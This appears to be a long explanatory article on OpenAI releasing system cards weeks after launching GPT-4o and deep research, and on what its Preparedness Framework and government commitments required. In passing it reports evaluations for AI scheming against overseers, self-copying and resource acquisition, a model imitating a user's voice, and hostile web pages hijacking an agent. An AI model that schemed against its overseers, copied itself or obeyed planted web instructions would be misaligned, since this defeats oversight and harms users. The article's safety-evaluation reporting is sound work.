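# OpenAI system cards published weeks after product launch

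## System cards, staged releases and what OpenAI had promised to publish

A system card is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes what a new release can do, what risks testers found in it and which safeguards the company added. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI opened deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations, to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February. Critics said the delay went against promises OpenAI had made to governments. OpenAI replied that this was a limited release and that the card would come when access widened. The disagreement depends on what OpenAI had promised to publish and by when, which is set out in a handful of mostly short documents.

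### What a system card contains and who reads it

System cards grew out of model cards, an idea that came mostly from researchers at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. The record would identify the model's makers, version, and intended and excluded uses, and give separate test results for different groups of people. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face-recognition products and other systems, but only after companies had put them to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that some of the face-recognition products failed to detect her face at all. People choosing a model had no way to learn of such failures in advance. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted the documentation to accompany the release.

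A model card covers only the model, but a commercial product also has filters, usage rules, monitoring and tools such as a web browser, any of which can create or remove a risk. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, credits Meta with formalising the broader view that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 drew on both approaches, covering access controls, usage policies and monitoring for abuse as well as the model.

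That card is a fair example of the form. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from biorisk to law, and many of them tried to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI also compared an early version that had minimal safeguards with the version it launched. On an internal test of avoiding invented facts, the launched version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) refers to "the system card accompanying this release", so this card and the model appeared together.

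Such a document is useful to several kinds of reader. A company deciding whether staff may upload confidential files wants to know how easily a hostile web page could make the product leak them. An outside researcher wants the test methods in order to repeat them or find their gaps. Officials want to know how close a model has come to a dangerous capability. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of AI documentation, says that hospitals, schools and public agencies lack a clear view of model risks, and that many system cards are too high-level to act on. A card published on time can still lack detail, so there is some limit to what we can learn from the date alone.

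### The first Preparedness Framework

The system cards of 2024 and early 2025 took their risk ratings from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's written policy on catastrophic risk from December 2023 onward. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or of severe harm or death to many people. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category it rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical. The line between Medium and High mattered most, because a model rated above Medium could not be released to customers.

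| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes operators markedly more productive (for example, more than twice as fast) at key tasks in a cyberattack | With tools, finds and develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an attack from a detailed plan |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help in creating a threat |
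| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Produces content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or handles well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

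OpenAI's Preparedness team rated a model in two rounds. The team first tested the model without safety measures and in the worst form it could devise, which might include extra training for the particular misuse being tested. This gave the pre-mitigation score. The team then ran the same tests with safeguards in place to get the post-mitigation score. Only a model with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below could be deployed, and only one that scored High or below could be developed further. If a model scored too high, OpenAI could add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or restricting deployment to trusted parties, and test it again.

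Under the Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence from the tests and recommended a course of action. Its members came from across the company and were appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision, which the board of directors could reverse, and leadership could also decide without the group. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave the group a firmer role in the ratings themselves. The Preparedness team used "indicators" to translate test results into likely risk levels, and the group reviewed these and determined the level for each category. OpenAI did undertake to have qualified third parties audit the evaluations, but at intervals the group would specify or at the request of leadership or the board. Because the ratings were judgements by OpenAI's own people, an outsider who wanted to check a Medium rating needed the published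 evidence.

The Framework contained a Scorecard, a table with the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation level for each category. OpenAI made it one of the three sections of a public document and promised to update it frequently, so readers could reasonably expect to see current scores there. The December 2023 version held only a mock-up, with "X%" where results would go. In practice, OpenAI came to publish scorecards alongside individual system cards, as on the web page for its *Deep research System Card* (2025). The Framework made the reports and decisions behind the scores visible to the board and inside the company, but it had no equivalent provision for the public.

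The Framework defined "deployment" broadly. A footnote explained the word as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which almost certainly includes a launch to paying subscribers. OpenAI therefore needed a satisfactory rating before the first customer used deep research, and it says it did the testing before that launch. But the Framework set no date for publishing the results, so OpenAI did not have to show them to anyone outside the company by then. This version stayed in force until OpenAI issued a second one in April 2025.

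### Staged rollout and the ChatGPT tiers

OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released only the smallest version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers could look for signs of misuse.

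Over the following years this became a general principle that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in stages, watching what happens and applying the lessons to the next stage. In the GPT-4 card, the company described its approach as balancing risk reduction, useful applications and "learning from deployment". The argument has some force, because the dozens or hundreds of people who test a system before launch cannot anticipate everything that a large population of users will try. Iterative deployment is also compatible with early documentation, since a company can release a system to a small group, publish what it knows on the same day and revise the document as it learns more.

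OpenAI had released a weaker version of GPT-2 to everybody first, but by 2025 it often released new ChatGPT features to subscribers on more expensive plans before others. Individuals could use the Free tier, pay $20 a month for Plus or pay $200 a month for Pro. Organisations had Team, Edu and Enterprise plans. Developers could separately access many of OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model.

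Deep research went to Pro users first, with Plus and Team next, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Pro subscribers began with 100 queries a month. On 25 February, Plus subscribers got access with 10 queries a month and the Pro allowance rose to 120, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that day. The query limits reduced use and the price reduced the number of users, but neither restricted access to trusted users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *We're in Deep Research* that anyone could pay the $200 and start using it.

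### The White House and Seoul commitments

By then, OpenAI had joined two sets of voluntary commitments. The first was the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), which contains eight commitments by leading AI companies. In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, so far as it can responsibly disclose them, and any performance limitations that bear on appropriate use. It should also discuss societal effects such as bias and give the results of the company's adversarial testing "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

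The commitment sets no deadline and does not define "public release" or "significant". The scope clause limits the commitments on models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. That frontier could be read as fixed in July 2023 or as moving with each new model. If it moves, a company could argue that a release that only matched its rivals needed no report.

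Other passages suggest early publication. When the White House introduced the commitments, it said companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explained that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". The sixth commitment is based on the premise that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a customer who gets the report three weeks late has used the system without that understanding. However, I would not read these passages as setting a deadline, because the introduction is a statement of principle and the operative sentence on reports gives no date.

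Even so, the passages do not set a deadline. The introduction states a principle, and the operative sentence on reports gives no date.

The second set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, had signed up. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text. Its scope is wider than that of the White House document, because it covers general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. It also contains more about timing, though mostly the timing of things other than system cards. Signatories must assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also had to publish a safety framework (a general policy on severe risks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework) by the next summit, which France hosted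 in February 2025.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. The signatories affirm a list of existing good practices, including one, worded almost identically to the White House heading, to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Another clause calls for public transparency about how they carry out their risk assessments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text defines "frontier AI" but not "release" or "deployment". A company could therefore assess a model before launch, publish the results a month later and still comply with the wording. Mowshowitz charged that the deep research launch went "strongly against the spirit" of the two sets of commitments, and their wording would hardly support a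 stronger charge.

OpenAI accepted that it owed the public a report on deep research, although it might have argued that a new feature is not a new model and needs no report. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that the company had not yet released on its own. On 7 February 2025, five days after the launch and shortly before the French summit, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The update presented system cards as the company's way of meeting the reporting commitment, described their contents in language very close to the White House text, and listed the cards issued since signing, including those for the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator. It also promised a card for deep research "before we expand access", a deadline of a kind that both sets of commitments lacked.

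## GPT-4o in 2024: a system card 87 days after launch

Before deep research, OpenAI had already left a longer gap between launch and system card with GPT-4o, a product open to far more people. It launched GPT-4o, its new flagship model, on 13 May 2024 and began offering it to ChatGPT users that day, including those on the Free tier. It published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August. That single figure is a little misleading because OpenAI released GPT-4o in parts. Customers could give the model text and images from May, but the new voice feature reached its first users only at the end of July. The card therefore came long after the wide release of text and image input, but only nine days after a small trial of the voice feature began and before most subscribers had access to it.

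### Text and images in May, voice from July

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT spoke using a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another converted the reply to speech. The main model received only the transcript, without the speaker's tone, and with GPT-4 the user waited 5.4 seconds on average. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to process sound directly, and its launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds.

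Customers did not get that ability in May. The launch-day release accepted text and images but produced only text. Free users had access, Plus subscribers had message limits up to five times higher, and developers could use the model through the API at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Two days after the launch, Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that subscribers had the new model without its new voice and image-output features. The app's labelling made it easy to assume that these had arrived too.

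OpenAI said in the launch post that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and that it needed weeks or months of work on infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing it. It planned a voice trial for the end of June but, according to ForkLog, postponed it by a month. OODA Loop's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT's hyperrealistic voice to some paying users* says the company delayed the trial to improve safety measures.

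OpenAI began a trial of Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July with a small group of Plus subscribers. It notified them by email and in the app, but VentureBeat, in *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile*, could not establish how it had chosen them. The trial did not include the video and screen-sharing functions demonstrated in May. In its announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today*, OpenAI said it planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn and would share a detailed safety report "in early August". It published the report on schedule, and the wider voice rollout followed in September.

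### What customers could read before August

At launch, OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework and that the model "does not score above Medium risk" in any of the four categories. It had tested the model with and without safeguards, as the Framework required, and more than 70 outside experts had also looked for risks. OpenAI promised further details in a "forthcoming system card" but gave no date for it.

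A customer could learn from this that OpenAI considered the model safe enough to release under its own policy, but not whether the rating for, say, biological threats was Low or Medium, which tests it was based on, or how the model had scored.

OpenAI then released a second model, relying on the same unpublished work. It made GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version, available to developers and to Free, Plus and Team users on 18 July, 21 days before it published the GPT-4o system card. In its announcement, *GPT-4o mini* (2024), OpenAI said that the model had the same built-in safeguards as GPT-4o, and again referred readers to a system card and a scorecard that it had not yet published.

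Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, complained repeatedly about the missing material. He said the blanket statement in the launch post was no substitute for the promised scorecard. He suspected that OpenAI had not decided between Low and Medium in some categories, though his argument did not depend on this. He also argued that the White House commitments required OpenAI to publish its evaluations and red-teaming results.

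OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" section to the GPT-4o launch page between 24 and 26 July, according to Stein-Perlman, who compared archived copies. The section gave only an overall rating, which was Medium both before and after safeguards. The page now has a full table of ratings by category, labelled "Updated May 8, 2024", so visitors could easily believe that OpenAI published those ratings at launch.

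Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that OpenAI took public credit for following its Framework without admitting that it was behind. He thought it would probably have been enough for OpenAI to admit the delay and give a plan for fixing it. He was right that the ratings and results were missing. He was a little harsh about the plan, since OpenAI had twice announced a forthcoming card and on 30 July had said when to expect its safety report. However, OpenAI had not acknowledged being late, and for most of the period it gave no date.

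### The results for text, published after wide release

Most of the Preparedness testing in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covered the model's text capabilities, which customers had been using since May. The Safety Advisory Group recommended ratings of Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and a borderline Medium for persuasion. Under the Preparedness Framework, the highest category rating becomes the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall.

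To test cybersecurity skills, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with software tools and ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 1% of the professional-level tasks. It often started with a reasonable approach but failed to try another when the first did not work. To test autonomy, OpenAI checked whether the model could carry out the steps needed to copy itself and acquire resources, such as setting up another language model on a rented server. It completed some steps but never a whole task in 100 trials.

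The biology test best shows what outsiders had been unable to examine. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from a special version of GPT-4o that never refused. It published the pass rates only as a chart and rated the risk Low. In *GPT-4o system card*, a post written the day the card was published, Stein-Perlman read the chart as showing that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users", which OpenAI had not said in words. Meaningful help to experts was enough for a Medium rating, but OpenAI did not explain how large a boost it would have counted as meaningful. The Low rating may well have been right, but outsiders could not begin to debate it until the model had been in general use for almost three months.

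To rate persuasion, OpenAI compared how far text by GPT-4o and articles by professional writers shifted participants' opinions on political topics including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. It judged the results against thresholds it had registered beforehand. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than the human articles overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. This put GPT-4o marginally above the threshold for a Medium rating, which was still low enough for release.

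METR and Apollo Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also tested GPT-4o, but only after its launch. OpenAI brought them in "following the text output only deployment". METR ran GPT-4o on long tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and compared it with people working under time limits. In the PDF edition of the card, OpenAI reports that METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the skills a model would need for scheming, meaning gaming its overseers in pursuit of a goal, and thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

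A card published in May could not have contained these results, so the wait produced a fuller document. But METR and Apollo could not have warned anyone before the release. Stein-Perlman called their work "better than nothing" and said testing before deployment would have been much better.

The web and PDF editions of the card, both dated 8 August, differ on some figures. METR's set has 77 tasks in the web edition and 86 in the PDF. On a test of whether the model avoids unsafe output, the web edition gives 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio, while the PDF gives 0.95 and 0.93. These differences don't change any risk rating.

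### The results for voice, published before wide release

The card was much more timely on voice, which takes up most of its discussion of safety problems. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. A group of ten tested early versions, and later groups of 30 and 65 tested versions with more safeguards. In the last phase, 65 people held live conversations through the iPhone app. Testing continued for about six weeks after the text launch and ended a month before the first subscribers tried the new voice mode.

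OpenAI found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. In a recording published with the card, the model shouts "No!" and then, unprompted, continues in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, which tended to occur in noisy places or when somebody coughed.

OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, recorded with actors, and added a separate program that listens to the output and cuts off any other voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voices, but it also ended some harmless conversations. OpenAI was still working on that problem for languages other than English.

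OpenAI's remedies for other voice risks were less complete. To protect privacy, it trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98%. GPT-4o correctly handled 84% of questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, up from 60%. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards, and said that its protections against such problems were "nascent or still in development". Some early testers used language that suggested attachment to the model, such as "This is our last day together".

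OpenAI tested spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recorded clip of GPT-4o or a person, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how much their preferences between hypothetical parties had shifted, and did so again a week later.

| What participants heard | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
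|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the immediate persuasive effect of human ones, and its audio clips had 78%. Little effect remained after a week. OpenAI rated voice Low for persuasion, so the overall Medium rating came entirely from text, which was already in general use. Some press coverage missed this distinction. McKay's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* praised the card for disclosing more than is normal in the industry, but placed the persuasion risk "particularly in audio".

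OpenAI published this information nine days after some subscribers joined the voice trial on 30 July, but before other Plus subscribers could use the feature. Stein-Perlman updated his complaint after the card came out, thanking OpenAI for the scorecard and the results. He said he had got most of what he wanted, although the card was "kinda light on details" about the Preparedness evaluations.

### Why the card took 87 days

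OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained the date. The closest it came was saying in the launch post that the card would address "the full range of GPT-4o's modalities". This suggests that the company wanted a single document covering text, images and voice, and so waited until voice was nearly ready. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI promised its safety report on the day the voice trial began. That would explain why the voice results came out in August, but OpenAI could have published the text results in May and added to them later.

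Time pressure may also have contributed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough but conceded that it was "not the best way to do it". He said the company had kept an earlier, already tested version ready to launch instead if the results were alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

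Neither of them was explaining when the card would appear. A team that finishes testing just before a launch probably won't have a long report ready that day, which might explain a delay of some weeks. The delay of the ratings themselves until August is harder to explain. If the "May 8" label on the launch page is accurate, OpenAI had settled the ratings five days before the first customer used the model.

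## Deep research in February 2025: the launch and OpenAI's rule for when a card was due

Within a day of launching deep research, OpenAI defended the missing system card by saying that few people had access to the product. It had not made this argument about the late GPT-4o card, and could hardly have done so, since even Free users had access to that model from the first day. Mowshowitz, who had asked the company about the missing deep research card, reported that OpenAI was following a general rule under which a card was due when some groups of customers got access, but not when others did. OpenAI released three other products within a few weeks of deep research, so the rule can be compared with what the company did.

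### What Pro subscribers got

A subscriber selects deep research in ChatGPT's message box, types a question and attaches any files that might help. The model searches the web, reads pages, images and PDFs, and changes its approach when it finds something unexpected. It can also write and run short programs to analyse data or draw graphs. A sidebar shows its steps and sources, and ChatGPT notifies the user when the report is ready. OpenAI aimed deep research at people in finance, science, policy and engineering, but also suggested using the product to choose a car or furniture.

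OpenAI taught the model these skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Some tasks had one correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric. A reasoning model graded the attempts, as OpenAI later explained in the system card.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, so Pro subscribers were using a version of the model before OpenAI released o3 itself. The deep research card was the only system card to cover any version of the full-size o3 until the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* appeared in April 2025.

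OpenAI's main evidence of progress was deep research's score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The company's earlier reasoning model o1 had scored 9.1%, and o3-mini, a smaller model in the o3 family, had scored 13.0% on the text-only questions. The comparison favors deep research because it could browse the web and run code during the test. The increase was still large enough to make people ask what else the model had become better at.

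Subscribers soon used the tool for serious medical and legal questions. *We’re in Deep Research* collected some early reactions. One user had consulted it on two cancer cases, and another on treatments for his daughter's brain tumour. A third gave it the complaint from his own lawsuit and asked it to argue the other side, but was disappointed because it had relied on poor websites that oversimplified the law.

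OpenAI warned in the launch post that deep research could invent facts, might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Pro users could read about these research limits on the first day, but not about whether the tool might help somebody plan an attack or assemble a profile of a private person, although OpenAI was testing for both.

### From Pro to Plus in 23 days

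OpenAI said it started with Pro subscribers and limited them to 100 queries a month because deep research needed a great deal of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in his announcement that Plus subscribers would later get about 10 and Free users a very small number, and that the company was working on a more efficient version.

The first release left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Pro users in those places got access on 5 February. On 25 February OpenAI opened deep research to all Plus users and published the system card, about a week earlier than the launch post had indicated.

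It is less clear when organisations got access. In the launch post, OpenAI said Plus and Team users would be next, followed by Enterprise, but its note for 25 February mentions only Plus. Team, Enterprise and Edu users had deep research by 24 April, when OpenAI raised their allowance to 25 queries a month. By then, Free users had five queries a month through a cheaper version that ran on a different model.

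On 3 February OpenAI had promised a card "when we widen access to Plus users". On 7 February, in the update on its voluntary commitments, it promised one "before we expand access", though on 5 February it had already expanded access to Pro subscribers in some thirty European countries without publishing a card. Evidently OpenAI was counting new subscription plans, not new countries within the Pro plan. It published the card on the day of the Plus rollout, which kept the 3 February promise exactly and the 7 February promise closely enough.

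### What OpenAI said about safety before the card

The launch post had no section on safety. Under the heading "Access", OpenAI said it would spend the coming weeks and months improving its infrastructure, monitoring the release and "conducting even more rigorous testing". It presented this as an example of iterative deployment. It expected to give Plus users access in about a month if all safety checks continued to meet its standards.

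The word "continue" implied that deep research had already passed some checks, but OpenAI did not say which. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the passage "very vague". He could not tell whether the company had run automated tests and left red teaming for later. He also could not tell whether it would stop the deployment if later testing produced a High rating, at which its policy barred release.

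OpenAI answered part of this on 3 February, in a paragraph near the end of the launch post. It also gave Mowshowitz the same text as a formal statement. OpenAI said it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on the early version of o3 and rated it Medium risk. It said it had also tested the additional dangers of web browsing and added new safeguards. It would keep testing and monitoring "the current limited release", and would describe its findings and safeguards in a system card when Plus users got access.

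A copy of OpenAI's page printed on 21 February contains this paragraph, so the paragraph was public before the card.

OpenAI told customers in the statement that the model had qualified for release under the company's own policy, but gave them little to check. The word "Medium" linked to the Preparedness Framework, which defined the rating but did not explain why OpenAI had chosen it. OpenAI also did not give the ratings for the separate categories, so nobody outside the company could know that this was the first model it had rated Medium for cybersecurity.

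The statement did not specify whether the testing came before the launch, but OpenAI confirmed in the system card that it did. The company then used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". It did not give dates for its external red teamers' work, so it has only partly answered Brundage's question about red teaming.

### The rule as Mowshowitz reported it

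The formal statement concerned only deep research, but in *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz also described what he understood to be OpenAI's position on releases in general. By his account, OpenAI tests a model under the Preparedness Framework before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to share safety information only when it makes a new model available to Plus, Free or API users. A release to Pro users alone does not create that obligation. Mowshowitz said he had confirmation that this was how OpenAI understood its obligations "going forward".

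This is his paraphrase. He printed the formal statement in full, but he did not quote anyone on the rule or name the person who confirmed it, so its exact wording and any exceptions are unknown. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own version. The closest it came was its promises on 3 and 7 February, which were only about deep research. The first Preparedness Framework set conditions for releasing a model but did not mention subscription plans.

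Still, Mowshowitz's account is probably right in substance. OpenAI publicly called the release limited and said it would publish the card when Plus users got access, as one would expect if it were following such a rule. Mowshowitz also had no obvious reason to invent a justification for OpenAI, since he disagreed with where it had drawn the line.

The rule, as he reported it, does not cover the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans. It also does not define a new model, so it is unclear whether a feature like deep research counts. Its largest gap is the lack of a time limit. If OpenAI had limited deep research to the Pro plan for a year, the rule would not have required it to publish a card during that year, however many people subscribed.

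The rule also cannot describe what OpenAI did in 2024. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both went to Free users and API developers at launch, so the rule would have required OpenAI to publish safety information on each model's launch day. The words "going forward" might mean that OpenAI had since adopted a stricter standard, or that it worked out the rule in early February 2025, when people were asking where the deep research card was. The public documents are not enough to determine which.

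### Operator, o3-mini and GPT-4.5

Between 23 January and 27 February 2025, OpenAI released deep research and three other products with system cards. The last column of the table applies the rule as Mowshowitz described it.

| Product | Launch | First customers | System card | Card due at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January | Pro users in the United States | 23 January | No |
| o3-mini | 31 January | Free, Plus, Team and Pro users; selected API developers | 31 January | Yes |
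| Deep research | 2 February | Pro users, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 25 February | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February | Pro users; API developers on all paid tiers | 27 February | Yes |

All four dates fit the rule. But the dates for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 are weak evidence for it, because they would be the same if OpenAI's policy were to publish every card on launch day.

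OpenAI designed o3-mini as a cheap reasoning model for science, mathematics and coding, and it was the first reasoning model that Free users could try. In the launch post, OpenAI (2025) referred readers to the system card for safety evaluations and called it the "source of truth" for some coding results. The card was dated 31 January (OpenAI, 2025), and its web page listed a rating for each category, including Low for cybersecurity and the company's first Medium for model autonomy. Two days later, OpenAI launched deep research, which ran on the full-size o3, but it didn't give customers ratings by category for another three weeks.

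Like deep research, GPT-4.5 was available only to Pro users in ChatGPT on its first day. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) shows that the company also offered a preview to developers on every paid tier of its API, which was enough under the rule to make a card due at once. Plus users had to wait until the following week, and all of them had the model by 5 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025). Reuters' *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 preview for pro users and developers* (2025) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had run out of capacity on its GPUs, the chips that run its models. The wait was therefore at least partly due to a hardware shortage, so a Pro-first release is not always a safety measure.

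In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model performed below deep research on most Preparedness evaluations, and rated it Low for both cybersecurity and model autonomy, where deep research had received Medium. Yet OpenAI published GPT-4.5's card on the model's first day and deep research's card after 23 days, because its rule depends on who has access to a model, not on how capable the model is.

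The GPT-4.5 card also contained results from METR and Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-4o only after its launch. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for a week. OpenAI saved some work by reusing difficult test questions from the red teaming of o3-mini and deep research instead of commissioning new human red teaming. Even so, the card shows that OpenAI could sometimes publish outside results on launch day.

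Operator is a much better test because it was the only one of the other products released solely to Pro users. It is an agent that controls its own web browser for tasks such as filling in forms or ordering groceries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the first customers were Pro users in the United States, and developers could not yet access the underlying model through the API. The rule therefore did not require a card, but OpenAI published one the day Operator launched.

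OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gave ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for the other Preparedness categories, and described the work of external red teamers in twenty countries. OpenAI had also run the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI said it had cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90% by having Operator ask for confirmation before important actions. Subscribers could read all of this before trying Operator on their email accounts.

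OpenAI also justified Operator's small audience in much the same way as it would later justify deep research's. It said it was "starting small" to make the rollout safe, and *Computer-Using Agent*, its research post about the model, cited its strategy of iterative deployment. In Operator's system card, OpenAI explained more specifically that the red teamers had avoided tasks that could do real harm and so might have missed the worst cases, and that it wanted to watch a limited group of users closely before expanding access. Ten days later, it launched deep research to a similarly limited group and told the public to wait for deep research's card.

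Operator does not contradict the rule, which only sets a minimum. But the rule cannot fully explain why the deep research card was late, because it also allowed OpenAI to delay Operator's card, and OpenAI did not.

One possible reason is that the Operator card was easier to produce. OpenAI had built the model on GPT-4o, which already had a card, and carried over its ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity. That left one test to adapt in each of the other two categories. Deep research ran on a newer and more capable model, and it could look up answers online, which made some existing tests unreliable. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might instead have rushed the launch to draw attention away from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he stressed that this was unconfirmed. Either explanation would account for the card not being ready on 2 February, but OpenAI has publicly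 mentioned only the limited release and the further testing.

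## What the deep research system card reported

OpenAI's system card for deep research ran to 35 pages, most of them about test results that the company had not published before. Pro subscribers had known since 3 February that OpenAI rated the model Medium risk overall. In the card, published on 25 February, OpenAI disclosed that this was its first model rated Medium for cybersecurity, and that it expected its models would soon be able to help novices create biological threats. OpenAI also published figures on how often a hostile web page could hijack the product. These results describe the model of February 2025. By February 2026 deep research ran on GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*).

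### What OpenAI had already disclosed

In a discussion of *OpenAI releases deep research agent* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter asked, "No system card, no preparedness evaluations?" OpenAI's statement of 3 February settled whether it had done preparedness evaluations. The table compares what OpenAI had published on its launch page by 21 February with what it added in the system card.

| Subject | Public by 21 February | New on 25 February |
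|---|---|---|
| Preparedness ratings | Medium overall | Medium in each of the four categories, with results |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing specific | First Medium rating and scores on hacking challenges |
| Biological threats | Nothing specific | Warning that models were close to the High threshold |
| Hostile web pages | OpenAI had tested the risks of browsing and added safeguards | Types of attack and their success rates |
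| Personal data | Nothing specific | Scores with and without safeguards |
| Invented facts | A "notably lower rate" than existing ChatGPT models | Error rates for deep research and three other models |
| Test answers on the web | OpenAI had found leaked answers to one research benchmark and blocked some sites | How far such leaks inflated the hacking scores |

The overall rating alone did not show how deep research was rated in each category. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* also rated the smaller o3-mini Medium overall, but Low for cybersecurity, where deep research was rated Medium. The two had the same ratings in the other three categories, so a reader who assumed in early February that all their ratings matched would have been wrong only about cybersecurity.

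### Cybersecurity

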